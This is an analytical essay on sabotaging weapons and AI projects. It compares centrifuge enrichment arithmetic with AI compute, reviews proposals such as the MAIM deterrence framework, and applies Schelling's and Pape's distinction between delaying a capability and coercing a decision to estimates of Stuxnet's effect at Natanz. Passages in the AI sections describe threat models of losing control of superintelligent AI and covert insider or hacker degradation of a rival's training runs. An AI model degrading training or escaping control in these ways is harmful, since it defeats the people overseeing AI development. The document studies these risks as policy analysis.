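# Sabotage to delay an AI project and sabotage to change its owner's decision

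## Uranium enrichment, AI computing power and the proposal to stop projects by sabotage

Sabotage is deliberate damage to a rival's equipment, materials or work, usually done in secret. States have long used it against programmes they feared, especially nuclear weapons programmes. Since 2023 some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed attacking, or threatening to attack, projects that aim to build AI far more capable than people. The closest precedent is Iran, where a computer worm, explosions and, from June 2025, overt air strikes have damaged uranium enrichment plants.

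A state that sabotages such a programme may want to delay it, so that it reaches some milestone later than it would have without the attack, or may want the government behind it to give it up. People who plan or praise sabotage often discuss both aims together, although an attack can achieve one and not the other. Judging whether an attack would achieve either aim requires some knowledge of which parts of the programme can be damaged.

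### How enrichment works and what sets its pace

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, variants of the element with the same chemistry but slightly different masses. About 99.3 per cent is uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent is uranium-235. Of the two, only uranium-235 can sustain a nuclear chain reaction by itself. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5 per cent, while bomb designers prefer more than 90 per cent. Low-enriched uranium (LEU) formally covers everything below 20 per cent, but the LEU that matters most here is enriched to a few per cent and serves as both reactor fuel and feedstock for further enrichment.

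The isotopes behave alike chemically, so a plant has to separate them by weight, a process John Holdren describes in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026). Operators feed the uranium, as a gas, into a centrifuge whose rotor spins at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier U-238 molecules press towards the wall, so the gas near the axis becomes very slightly richer in U-235. One pipe carries this richer gas to the next machine, and another returns the poorer gas to the previous one. Each centrifuge handles little gas and enriches it only a little, so engineers run machines side by side to process more gas and one after another to enrich it further. The Federation of American Scientists' *How a Centrifuge Works* calls this arrangement a cascade.

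Enrichment effort is measured in separative work units (SWU). Thermodynamics fixes how many SWU a job takes, based on the concentrations going in and coming out, whatever the type of machine. In Holdren's examples, with 0.3 per cent of U-235 left in the waste, a kilogram of 5 per cent uranium takes 7.29 SWU and a kilogram of 93 per cent uranium, which is bomb material, takes 202. A plant that starts from 5 per cent LEU needs only 58 more SWU for each kilogram of bomb material, so 71 per cent of the work was already done in making the LEU. This is because enrichment consists mostly of removing U-238, and most of that is gone by the time the uranium reaches 5 per cent.

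What remains is division:

$$\text{time} = \frac{\text{separative work still to do}}{\text{working machines} \times \text{SWU per machine per year}}$$

Iran's oldest centrifuges each deliver about 0.8 to 1 SWU a year and its newest 6 to 10, while a modern Western commercial machine delivers 50. Output also depends on how many centrifuges are working. In early 2011, Albright and Stricker reported in *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* that only about 60 per cent of the centrifuges installed at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, were enriching uranium. They put the failure rate of the IR-1, the first Iranian model, at about 10 per cent a year, so any damage from sabotage adds to considerable ordinary breakage.

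The time a plant needs to make enough uranium for a bomb depends on both its number of centrifuges and the uranium it starts with. Suppose a plant has 5,000 working centrifuges, each with a capacity of 1 SWU a year, and a bomb needs 25 kilograms of 93 per cent enriched uranium, Holdren's round figure for an implosion weapon. The table gives the time to produce that amount from three starting materials, before and after an attack that destroys half the centrifuges. The separative work follows from Holdren's figures, and the times assume that the state already has enough of the starting material and loses no time rearranging its pipes.

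| Starting material | Work still to do | 5,000 machines | 2,500 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7% U-235) | 5,050 SWU | 12 months | 24 months |
| LEU (5%) | 1,450 SWU | 3.5 months | 7 months |
| Uranium at 60% | 133 SWU | 10 days | 19 days |

The same attack delays this state by a year if it starts from natural uranium, but by little more than a week if it has a stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, the highest level Iran is known to have produced. The delays differ because breaking centrifuges slows only the enrichment still to be done and leaves the existing stock intact.

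These are called breakout times, meaning how long a state would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. *Uranium Enrichment*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives a similar comparison for a plant with nearly 6,000 early centrifuges, which could make about 40 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year from natural uranium and about 180 from uranium enriched to 3.5 per cent. Breakout time leaves out designing and building the weapon, for which Holdren cites estimates from a month to a year. It also covers only plants that outsiders know about, whereas all six countries that NTI lists as having broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty with illicit nuclear work used covert facilities. And it is counted from a political decision that the state may never take, so an observer can learn about a government's means from a long breakout time but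 very little about its intentions.

### What an AI project consists of

Chips are the machines that determine how fast an AI project can move. Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, comes mostly from specialised processors that developers install by the thousand in data centres. A 100-megawatt AI data centre draws about as much power as a mid-sized American city such as Dayton, Ohio, according to *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) from FPRI, an American foreign-policy think tank. Large data centres now often need gigawatts, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), and in some parts of the United States securing power and a grid connection takes years.

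In a training run, chips process a huge body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Developers save copies of the weights during the run so that a crash loses only the work done since the last copy. They also use the same kinds of chips to answer users' queries once the model is finished, and to run experiments that help researchers decide what to try next. Brookings reports that these other uses appear to take a growing share of compute.

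The rest of a project is people and knowledge. Researchers keep finding better methods, which can achieve the same capability with less compute. This is usually called algorithmic progress.

Some of these parts are easy to damage. Data centres are hard to conceal and often physically vulnerable, according to Brookings, and chips are useless without power or cooling. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. Amazon confirmed structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from the fire-suppression systems. *Data Center Warfare*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, places the three sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and describes interrupted services to banks and payment platforms. An intruder or a disloyal employee could steal, corrupt or delete software, training data and weights, though a good copy kept elsewhere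 would undo much of the harm. An attack on a building would not erase what researchers know about how to build the system.

Chips resemble centrifuges, and saved weights and known methods resemble a stock of LEU, because they are completed work that is not undone by the loss of machines. The comparison fails in two ways, both of which favour the AI project. First, weights and methods can be copied to other sites, whereas uranium is a physical stock in a particular place. Second, a kilogram of 93 per cent uranium will always take 202 SWU from the same starting point, but the compute required for a given AI capability falls as methods improve, including while a damaged data centre is being repaired.

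### From an enforced moratorium to mutual sabotage

The best-known early call for force against AI projects came in March 2023, just after an open letter asked for a six-month pause in AI development. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), who had warned for some twenty years that superhuman AI could kill everyone, replied in *TIME* with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He asked for a worldwide halt to large training runs with no end date. He wanted governments to track every graphics processor sold and to cap the compute anyone could use for training, lowering the cap over the years to offset algorithmic progress. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

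Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, disagreed about whether to call this treaty enforcement. One objected that bombing a country that had never signed the treaty was not enforcement. Another answered that a state openly violating the ban on biological weapons might expect the same treatment whether or not it had signed, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come first. On either view, the strike would be public, and everyone would know the rule, the penalty and the attacker.

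Two years later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a version of the idea that did not require an agreement. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time. The paper begins with what a government would fear if a rival came close to superintelligence, defined as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger every country, or it might keep control and gain a "strategic monopoly", a degree of power that no other state could check. The rival's lead could grow quickly, because AI systems might take over AI research itself. The paper notes that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year.

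From this they conclude that rivals would act to stop such a project. Its scale makes it visible by satellite and, in their view, fairly easy to disrupt. Building it underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers would still be a danger. Any state that seeks a monopoly should therefore expect others to disable its project, which gives it a reason not to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because attacking would lead to its own destruction. They present MAIM first as a description of the existing situation between the AI superpowers, and then as something to maintain.

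Their measures form a ladder of escalation. The lowest step is espionage, which a state uses to learn what its rival is building. The next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly degrade a project so that the finished model performs worse than expected. They compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz. The steps after that are cyberattacks that the victim is certain to notice, then physical attacks on data centres, which they think are likely unnecessary. The highest step is wider hostilities, including threats to things unconnected with AI. To keep a clash from escalating, they want rivals to share an understanding of these steps, build large data centres far from cities and accept inspection.

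Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, soon restated the scheme as one of four possible futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They call it "Threat of Sabotage" and stress that it depends on many assumptions. States must be able to see and reach each other's projects. Both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they could lapse. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for a rival state to get in. Barnett and Scher list "ambiguous stability" among the scheme's drawbacks, and there is still dispute over whether the threat would deter anyone.

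### Covert and clandestine action

The phrase "covert sabotage" conflates two kinds of secrecy that Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer (2025) distinguish in *Sand in the gears*. An action is clandestine if the target does not know that it happened. It is covert, or deniable, if the target may see the effects but the sponsor hides or does not admit its part. American law likewise defines covert action by the intention that the role of the United States "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly".

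In the 1970s, for example, saboteurs planted explosives on a reactor core bound for Iraq while it sat in a French port. Reports attribute the operation to Israel. A bombed reactor core is hard to overlook, so the saboteurs needed to hide their sponsor rather than the attack. After a clandestine attack on an AI project, the training run would end with a mediocre model, and its developers would blame their own choices. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training results are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, which gives a saboteur cover. According to Rovner and colleagues, most sabotage has elements of both kinds, because the way in must stay secret, or the defenders will close it, while the effects show sooner or later.

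States value deniability mainly because it lowers the risk of a wider fight. A government that publicly names its attacker comes under pressure to retaliate, so even a victim that has a good idea who did it may prefer to keep quiet, repair its defences and study how the intruder got in. The attacker also avoids some of the diplomatic consequences of an open attack. The uncertainty does further damage, because engineers who cannot tell sabotage from bad workmanship may begin to distrust their equipment and one another.

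Secrecy also limits what an attacker can do. Rovner and colleagues describe a trade-off in which an operation big enough to matter strategically runs a high risk of discovery before it takes effect, while one small enough to stay hidden will probably achieve little. Some attackers deliberately give up part of the secrecy, denying the act in public but letting the victim guess who did it, because they want the victim to know what they can do.

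How much the victim of sabotage should know depends on whether the attacker wants to gain time or to change the victim's mind. In 2011 Albright and Stricker welcomed Iran's troubles at Natanz because they would "provide more time for diplomacy". Iran did not need to know who caused the troubles, or even that anybody did, for them to have that effect. Hendrycks and colleagues also want delay, since they expect the standoff to postpone superintelligence, but they also want the prospect of sabotage to persuade governments not to try to build it. Wrecking a machine delays a project whatever its owner thinks, but an owner needs a reason to abandon the project. It is far from obvious what reason an attack on an AI project gives its owner when nobody admits to it, or when the owner never learns that it happened.

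## The difference between denying a capability and coercing a decision

The standard account of this difference comes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote about nuclear strategy. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his *Arms and Influence* (1966), contrasts "taking what you want and making someone give it to you". An attacker that takes what it wants uses brute force. It needs to consider only the opponent's strength, and its method works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. An attacker that makes someone hand the thing over relies on what Schelling calls the power to hurt. Inflicting pain gains the attacker nothing directly, so it helps only if the victim changes its behaviour to avoid more, and it works best as a threat that the attacker never has to carry out.

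The same instrument can be used to deny a capability or to coerce a decision. Schelling's example is jail. A government that locks up criminals to keep them out of mischief measures success by how many it has behind bars, but if it wants the prospect of jail to deter crime, it measures success by how few it has to lock up. Similarly, a saboteur who wants to delay an enrichment plant counts the months lost to broken centrifuges, while one who wants the owner to close the plant would prefer to succeed without breaking any.

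Denial, in its physical sense, means reducing what a target can do, whatever it wants. Coercion means threatening or inflicting harm so that a target that could continue chooses to stop. According to Levy's *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, the political scientist Alexander George drew much the same distinction between negating an adversary's capabilities and influencing its will.

Coercion is easier when the target has not yet started. In *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the book, Schelling divides threats by who has to make the first move. A deterrent threat aims to keep an opponent from starting something, so the defender can lay a minefield and wait indefinitely. Schelling proposed the word "compellence" for a threat that aims to make an opponent act, or stop what it is already doing. The threatener then usually has to begin hurting the opponent and keep going until it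 yields. The threatener also has to set a deadline and explain how much will be enough, since a demand to "go back", unlike "stop where you are", doesn't specify how far.

Stopping a programme that already exists is mostly compellence, even when the state that wants it stopped calls it deterrence. A demand to end enrichment leaves open whether the owner may keep making reactor fuel, and a demand not to build superintelligence leaves open which training run would go too far. Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996), a study of air campaigns, uses "coercion" to mean only compellence. Schelling uses the word for deterrence too. His usage fits AI projects better because a threat against them concerns both work under way and steps nobody has yet taken.

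### Two meanings of "denial"

Strategists also use "denial" for a way of persuading people, which causes much confusion. The usage comes from deterrence theory. In *Deterrence and Defense*, Glenn Snyder (1961) tried to join discouraging an attack with being able to defeat it, two ideas that strategists had kept apart. In the terms Pape takes from Snyder, deterrence by punishment threatens a challenger with losses greater than anything it could gain. Deterrence by denial threatens to defeat the attempt, so that the challenger suffers losses by trying and gains nothing.

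Either way, the aim is to influence a decision. A high wall deters a thief by denial if he looks at it and goes home. If he tries to climb it and falls off, the wall has kept him out but failed to deter him.

Pape applies the idea to states that are already fighting. Coercion by denial means getting a target to give up by convincing it that its effort will fail. He writes the target's choice as

$$R = B\,p(B) - C\,p(C)$$

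where *R* is the value of continuing to resist, *B* is what the target hopes to gain, *p(B)* its chance of gaining it, *C* the cost of resisting and *p(C)* the chance of suffering that cost. The target concedes when *R* falls below zero. The table applies this to a government that is deciding whether to carry on with a project. The numbers are invented, and the cost column already allows for the chance of suffering the cost.

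| Situation | Value of success | Chance of success, as the owner sees it | Expected cost | Value of going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 60% | 30 | 30 |
| An attack costs a year, and the owner expects to recover | 100 | 60% | 40 | 20 |
| The owner expects heavy punishment unless it stops | 100 | 60% | 70 | −10 |
| The owner comes to believe that the project will probably fail | 100 | 20% | 30 | −10 |

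Sabotage that delays an AI project by a year physically denies the owner the capability for that time, but the owner carries on. Coercion makes the owner give up, through either fear of punishment or the belief that the project will fail. That belief need not match the state of the machines. Managers would keep spending on a project that saboteurs had ruined if they still felt confident in it, and they might shut a sound plant if they wrongly thought it was badly sabotaged.

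Pape's main finding is that, in conventional wars, convincing a state that it will fail works better than making its civilians suffer. American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 failed because guerrillas need few supplies and bombers could do little to stop those supplies. In 1972 the North switched to a large conventional invasion of the South. *Hammer and Anvil*, Pape's 2022 restatement of the theory, describes how similar bombing, combined with South Vietnamese ground forces, defeated that invasion and brought the North to negotiate. The North agreed to a cease-fire but did not withdraw from the territory it held in the South, because the bombing had not shown that the North would lose that territory.

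According to Pape, a state that succeeds at coercion has usually spent almost as much time and as many resources as it would have needed to defeat its opponent completely. A target may keep resisting even with only a small hope of success. His cases are air campaigns, mostly in disputes over territory, so they are an imperfect guide to laboratories and data centres. But if the pattern holds there, an attacker would have to be nearly able to stop a project outright before its owner thought it hopeless.

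It also means that physical denial and coercion by denial can look similar from outside. Pape separates them by asking whether the target could still have resisted when it gave in. Italy surrendered in September 1943, when the Allies held only a small part of its mainland, so he counts the surrender as coerced. By early May 1945 the German government could no longer organise concerted resistance, so the Allies did not need to persuade it to surrender.

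### Three tests

Three questions help to tell the aims apart:

1. Does the effect remain if the target never learns that anyone attacked it?
2. Does the harm stop if the target complies?
3. Does success need the target to choose anything?

For pure denial the answers are yes, no and no. For ordinary coercion they are no, yes and yes.

Losing half its centrifuges slows a plant's enrichment whether its managers suspect sabotage or blame a supplier. The attacker benefits if they suspect nothing, because they will not look for an intruder. *Can you have it both ways?* (Pischedda, Cheon and Moller, 2024) includes sabotage of military capabilities among the goals that an attacker is more likely to achieve in secret. A threat, however, can frighten only someone who notices it. Coercion by denial is harder to classify, because the owner must expect to fail but need not know why. Pape counts a concession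 as coerced even if the attacker neither demanded nor expected it, so an undetected attack might in principle qualify.

Coercion works only if the victim can escape the harm by complying. Schelling observes that a man who faces certain death may be terrified, but he has no choice to make. A coercer must therefore be able to stop the harm. It must also keep some damage in reserve, because once it has destroyed everything the target values, it has nothing left to threaten. An attacker that only wants delay needs to do neither. It would rather do all the damage at once, and the target's promise of good behaviour gives it no reason to hold off.

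Brute force cannot achieve aims that depend on the opponent's choice. Schelling illustrates this with unarmed combat. A fighter can disable a man with a blow, but to make him walk to jail, the fighter needs a painful hold that he eases as long as the man keeps walking. Similarly, sabotage can slow a plant without help from anyone who works there, but it cannot make the owner admit inspectors, hand over enriched uranium or keep the plant closed for ten years, because these require the owner's cooperation.

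### What coercion needs, and how deniability weakens it

For coercion to work, the target must know what the coercer demands, believe the threat and trust that complying will end the harm. Lonergan and Poznansky (2023), in *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?*, add that the threatened harm must outweigh whatever the target expects to gain. They think the promise to end the harm may be the most difficult part. Governments, for example, find economic sanctions hard to lift once they have imposed them. Schelling once tried to keep a child in line with the vague threat of his anger, until another child pointed out that "Daddy's mad already".

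*The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017) examines these problems for cyber operations. Deniability weakens each of the conditions. A target often infers the demand from the attacker's identity. Pischedda and colleagues note that it would draw different conclusions about what to concede if it blamed Russia than if it blamed Iran. In *Lost in Cyber Translation?*, Erica Borghard, who now publishes as Erica Lonergan, explains that a specific threat ("if X, then Y") may help the defender block the attack, so the attacker has to stay vague.

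Sabotage probably weakens the promise to stop attacking if the owner complies more than it weakens any other part of coercion. A government that denies its past attacks cannot openly offer to end them. Machines also break by themselves, and in a plant where one centrifuge in ten fails every year, an owner that had complied could not easily tell whether the sabotage had stopped. Giving up a programme also requires continued compliance. Schelling writes that when compliance means not resuming something, the coercer needs a pledge or a hostage, or has to be able to repeat the attack. A saboteur may be unable to repeat it if the defenders found and closed the way in after the first time.

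A deniable attack may still coerce, because few states usually have both the motive and the means, so victims can often guess who did it. Victims may even be too confident in their guess. Pischedda and colleagues told survey respondents about an unclaimed terrorist attack that, according to intelligence agencies and the media, a fictional armed group had probably carried out. Respondents who read that their own country was the victim confidently blamed the group more often than those who read about an attack on another country, although both had the same evidence. Anger accounted for part of the difference. Government officials also get angry, although governments have more information and more advisers than survey respondents do.

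An attacker can also identify itself privately. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence policy, argues that a quiet message, or a recognisable signature left in the attack, lets the victim concede without public pressure to retaliate. Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, considers the attribution problem exaggerated, because a coercer has to reveal what it wants even if it hides who it is. These are good arguments about covert action, but they do not apply to clandestine action, which leaves the victim with no attacker to identify.

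### Hard cases

Suppose a state kills a scientist who works on a rival's programme. The killing could deprive the programme of the scientist's skills, scare colleagues into resigning, or both. If nobody else has those skills, the programme slows down even if everyone believes the death was a car accident. The killing can scare colleagues into resigning only if they realise that it was murder and that they would be safer if they left.

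But sabotage can frighten the staff without coercing the government. Schelling makes this point about the bombing of London in 1940. The bombs might have panicked Londoners, but a few casualties were not going to coerce Churchill. To Churchill, people too frightened to go to work caused inefficiency, much as damaged transport did. Similarly, scientists who resign out of fear have made a decision, but their government has only lost staff and may want the programme as much as before.

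An accident that the victim takes for sabotage is harder to classify. Pischedda and colleagues warn that angry governments may be too quick to rule out an accident. If a fire stops a data centre and the owner wrongly blames a rival, the mistake does not lengthen the delay, but the owner may now fear a sabotage campaign. It might become more cautious or retaliate. The suspected rival has little control over which, because it has made no demand and has no attack to call off. So nobody is coercing the owner, although its mistake could still change its decision. When real sabotage passes for an accident, the delay is just as long, but the sabotage conveys no threat.

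A small attack may serve almost solely as a warning. During Donald Trump's first term, the *Washington Post* reported that US Cyber Command had flooded the networks of North Korea's intelligence agency with traffic. Borghard thinks the administration probably leaked the story to show its resolve. The attack caused at most a temporary disruption, so it had little value as denial. She also considers it a poor warning. The United States gave up little to carry it out, which made it weak evidence of resolve, and the leak revealed who had attacked but not what the attacker wanted. A more destructive operation might have made a stronger impression, but revealing it would have put US access to North Korean networks at risk.

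Export controls, which restrict the sale of certain goods abroad, involve no violence but can serve either aim. A government practises denial if it bars a rival from buying advanced chips and intends to keep the ban whatever the rival does. The ban becomes coercion if the government offers to lift it once the rival accepts limits on its AI projects. Schelling describes a case from June 1945, when French troops had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew from the Aosta Valley. The French depended completely on those supplies, and the message worked. Truman had made a demand and said that meeting it would end the cut-off. A rival facing a permanent chip ban can't end it by complying, so it can only look for other ways to get chips.

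Many attackers want both to deny a capability and to coerce a decision. The Rising Powers Initiative, describing Schelling's book, calls the bombing of North Vietnam "aimed at decisions as much as bridges". Pape notes that states often hope to get their way by coercion if possible and by decisive victory if necessary. In planning, however, the two aims can conflict. Keeping an attack secret may prolong the delay, but it also hides the demand. Pausing the attacks gives the owner a chance to comply and also time to make repairs. Sabotage usually depends on surprise, and in Pape's view strategies that depend on surprise have no coercive value, because a state cannot use them to threaten its target with defeat.

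### Whether every delay also coerces

A sceptic could reply that no attack is pure denial. Repairs cost money, a late project may be worth less, and the owner has to consider that the attackers may come back. Each delay makes continuing a little less attractive, and enough of them will lead the owner to decide to stop. On this view, delaying and coercing differ only in degree.

This objection has some merit. In the invented example above, the attack that delayed the project by a year lowered the value of continuing from 30 to 20. Three more with the same effect would bring that value below zero, and an owner who was already wavering might stop after one. The objection is stronger for AI than for the wars Pape studied. He treats the benefits of resisting as more or less fixed, because states do not usually change how much they value a territory during a dispute over it. In a race to build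 AI, a project that finishes second may be worth much less than one that finishes first, so a delay could reduce the benefits as well as raise the costs.

Attacks do not necessarily push the owner towards stopping. Pape also finds that states at war become less willing to abandon what they have already made sacrifices for, and that enemy attacks can harden opinion against any settlement. An owner who fears coming second might spend more after an attack, and one who had doubted the project's importance might take the attack as evidence that the project is valuable.

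Even when sabotage pushes the owner toward stopping, a coercer gains nothing until the owner gives in. Pape counts coercion as a failure if the attacker stops before the target concedes, if the attacks continue without producing compliance, or if the attacker imposes its demands only after completely defeating the target. By that standard, sabotage that makes a project finish a year late has failed as coercion if the owner never considered stopping, but it has fully succeeded for a state that wanted only a year's delay.

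After an attack, the owner's use of its remaining capacity shows more about which aim the attack served than the project's finish date does. The date by itself is not enough because a project also misses its date, and may never finish, when the owner gives up. If the owner rebuilds as fast as it can, it has lost time but still wants the programme. If it leaves working machines idle, it has made a decision, though possibly for reasons unrelated to the attack.

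## How long the Stuxnet worm delayed Iran's enrichment

Estimates of how far the Stuxnet computer worm set Iran back differ widely. The security company Kaspersky Lab put the loss at perhaps five years or more of progress towards a bomb, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, while a researcher at King's College London concluded that the worm may have helped Iran. Most of the estimates are based on the same events at Natanz, often on the same inspection reports. They differ mainly because people measured delay in different ways.

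### Baselines, milestones and the critical path

An analyst can find out when the programme reached a milestone, but has to guess when it would have done so without the attack. This guess, called the baseline, can affect the estimated delay more than the damage does. A plant that makes 80 kilograms of LEU a month both before and after an attack has lost nothing if its output would have stayed the same anyway, but it has lost a great deal if it was about to double its number of machines.

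The choice of milestone matters as much. Analysts of Iran have variously used the number of centrifuges installed, the number enriching, the stock of LEU and a finished bomb. The delay to a stock of LEU is easy to calculate:

$$\text{delay} = \frac{\text{LEU the plant failed to make}}{\text{LEU it makes per month while catching up}}$$

If sabotage stops a plant from making 240 kilograms of enriched uranium, and the plant now makes 80 kilograms a month, the sabotage has delayed it by three months. Breaking machines that were standing idle causes no delay, because it doesn't reduce output.

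Whether a delay to one step delays the whole project depends on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines the finishing date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state will have uranium for a bomb in 12 months and a working bomb design in 20. Delaying the uranium by six months does not delay the bomb, and delaying it by a year delays the bomb by only four months. The critical path may also include a political decision, because there is no finishing date to delay until the government orders a bomb. In 2012, American intelligence agencies believed that Iran had suspended major parts of its weapon work after 2003, as Sanger reported in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012).

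### What happened at Natanz

Stuxnet was malicious software that the United States and Israel developed to break centrifuges, according to the officials Sanger interviewed for the *New York Times*. It reached the computers that controlled the centrifuges, strained the rotors so that they failed early, and hid its activity from the operators. An early version was active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). A later version escaped from the plant and spread around the world, and an antivirus company in Belarus found it in mid-2010. One participant told Sanger that the original goal was only to "throw a little sand in the gears" and buy some time.

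Nobody outside Iran counted the broken centrifuges, so the best evidence comes from inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who visited every few months and recorded how many cascades Iran had installed and how many were enriching. Each cascade at the main Natanz plant then held 164 IR-1 centrifuges. The number of installed centrifuges peaked at 8,692 in November 2009. By the end of January 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in module A26, one section of the plant. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) inferred from the inspectors' reports that about 1,000 centrifuges had broken.

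The 11 cascades held 1,804 machines, so Iran seems to have switched off many that still worked. According to Sanger's sources, when a few centrifuges failed, the operators would shut down the whole group of 164 to look for sabotage, and cameras at the plant showed them carting away machines that had seemed to run well. When measuring the delay, it doesn't matter whether the worm or Iran took a machine out of service.

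Sanger dates the loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges to the weeks after the worm's escape in the summer of 2010, but the inspection reports fit that date badly and the winter of 2009–10 much better. According to *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010), the number of centrifuges enriching rose by 1,044 between late August and early November 2010. The number installed fell by 430, less than half the loss that Sanger describes.

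Stuxnet probably broke the thousand centrifuges. At the IR-1's usual failure rate of 10 per cent a year, about 150 of the roughly 5,900 machines spinning in November 2009 would have broken over the next three months anyway. A thousand failures is nearly seven times as many. Albright and colleagues considered a bad batch of parts as an alternative cause, but could not see why machines with such parts would run for months and then fail together. However, they found no confirmation that the plant used the equipment the worm targeted. Iran's president admitted problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges, while the head of its atomic energy organisation said that the virus had done no harm.

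### Two years, a few months or a gain

Ralph Langner, a German consultant who was among the first to analyse the worm's code, gave an early estimate of two years. In Katz's *Stuxnet virus set back Iran's nuclear program by 2 years*, published in the *Jerusalem Post* in December 2010, he said Iran would have to clean or throw out its infected computers, check its contractors' computers, replace equipment and rebuild centrifuges. The estimate covers how long the repairs would take and assumes that enrichment would have to wait for them, but Iran kept enriching through nearly all of them.

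Langner kept his two-year estimate three years later, in *To kill a centrifuge*, while conceding that the worm had neither destroyed a substantial number of machines nor much reduced LEU production. He thought the attackers had chosen to wear the plant down slowly. He argued that destroying every operating centrifuge at once would not have delayed Iran by more than two years either, because it had about 4,000 running in mid-2010 and another 5,000 ready to start. Pakistan lost 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981 and still got the bomb. The argument about spare machines is good, but it also undermines the two-year estimate. If Iran had more machines in reserve than in use, losing 1,000 should have delayed it by much less than two years.

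The official American estimate is close to Langner's. Sanger reported in June 2012 that internal Obama administration estimates put the setback at 18 months to two years, but that some experts inside and outside the government doubted this. Neither the calculation nor the baseline is public. The estimate covered the whole campaign of cyberattacks, which began under President Bush, so it may include more than one winter's damage. Officials also had a reason to want the campaign to look effective, since it was partly meant to persuade Israel not to bomb Natanz. In an interview summarised in GBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), Sanger said nobody would ever know whether Iran might otherwise have built far better centrifuges.

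The Institute for Science and International Security, the Washington research group of Albright and his co-authors, distinguished the milestones more carefully. By February 2011 it had concluded that the attack delayed the plant's expansion and used up part of a limited supply of replacement machines. The attack had not stopped or even delayed the build-up of LEU, according to the institute's report as quoted in Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011).

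Gregory Jones, an American defence analyst, thought even this overstated the delay. American officials had been saying that technical trouble at Natanz left Iran three to five years from being able to produce a bomb, up from earlier estimates of a year or less. Once the worm became known, the press credited it with the delay. In *The Pleasures of Self-Deception*, Jones (2011) pointed out that the number of cascades enriching had fallen by only 20 to 23 per cent, which would not make the same work take three to five times as long. If output had fallen in proportion for 18 months, Iran would have lost about four months of production, but Jones found that production had increased.

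Jones calculated in *Cyber Attack, What Cyber Attack?* (2011) that in March 2011 Iran could have turned its uranium stock into 20 kilograms of bomb material in 65 days. With a fifth fewer centrifuges it would have needed about 80 days, a delay of about two weeks, whereas officials spoke of years. They may have been including other obstacles, such as designing the weapon, but in that case the worm did not cause most of the delay. Israeli officials also disagreed with each other. In January 2011 the departing head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, said that Iran might not have a bomb before 2015, and the new head of military intelligence soon contradicted him, estimating two years.

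Ivanka Barzashka, a King's College researcher, went furthest in doubting that Stuxnet set Iran back. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), she considered the evidence of the worm's impact circumstantial and found no setback in the IAEA's inventory data, though she allowed that growth might otherwise have been faster. She also argued that the attack may have been a net benefit to Iran, because it exposed weaknesses that Iran could fix, made the Iranians more careful about security, and led the rest of the world to think that the programme was in trouble, "leaving Iran to progress quietly". The point about security is plausible, though it matters mostly for later attacks. The point about quiet progress is weaker, since the IAEA kept publishing its counts every quarter and sanctions were getting tougher. Malcolm Rifkind, a former British foreign secretary, objected that Stuxnet had undoubtedly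 slowed enrichment significantly, according to HuffPost UK's *Stuxnet Virus May Have Improved Iran's Ability To Enrich Uranium*.

Two academic studies reached conclusions between these positions. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay drew on the inspection reports, the institute's analyses and Sanger's reporting to conclude that at best the worm had caused "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself" (quoted in Glaser, *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*, 2017). Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University put the setback at fewer than three months in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, a Belfer Center brief on her longer study of what the operation cost each side.

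*Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017) gives order-of-magnitude estimates that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions, and argues that this comparison probably did not worry either side. Both seemed to value Iran's nuclear programme at roughly $10 billion a year. On that crude scale, a three-month delay would be worth about $2.5 billion, several times what the attack probably cost. An attack can therefore cost more than the damage it does and still be worthwhile for the attacker, provided that the delay is real.

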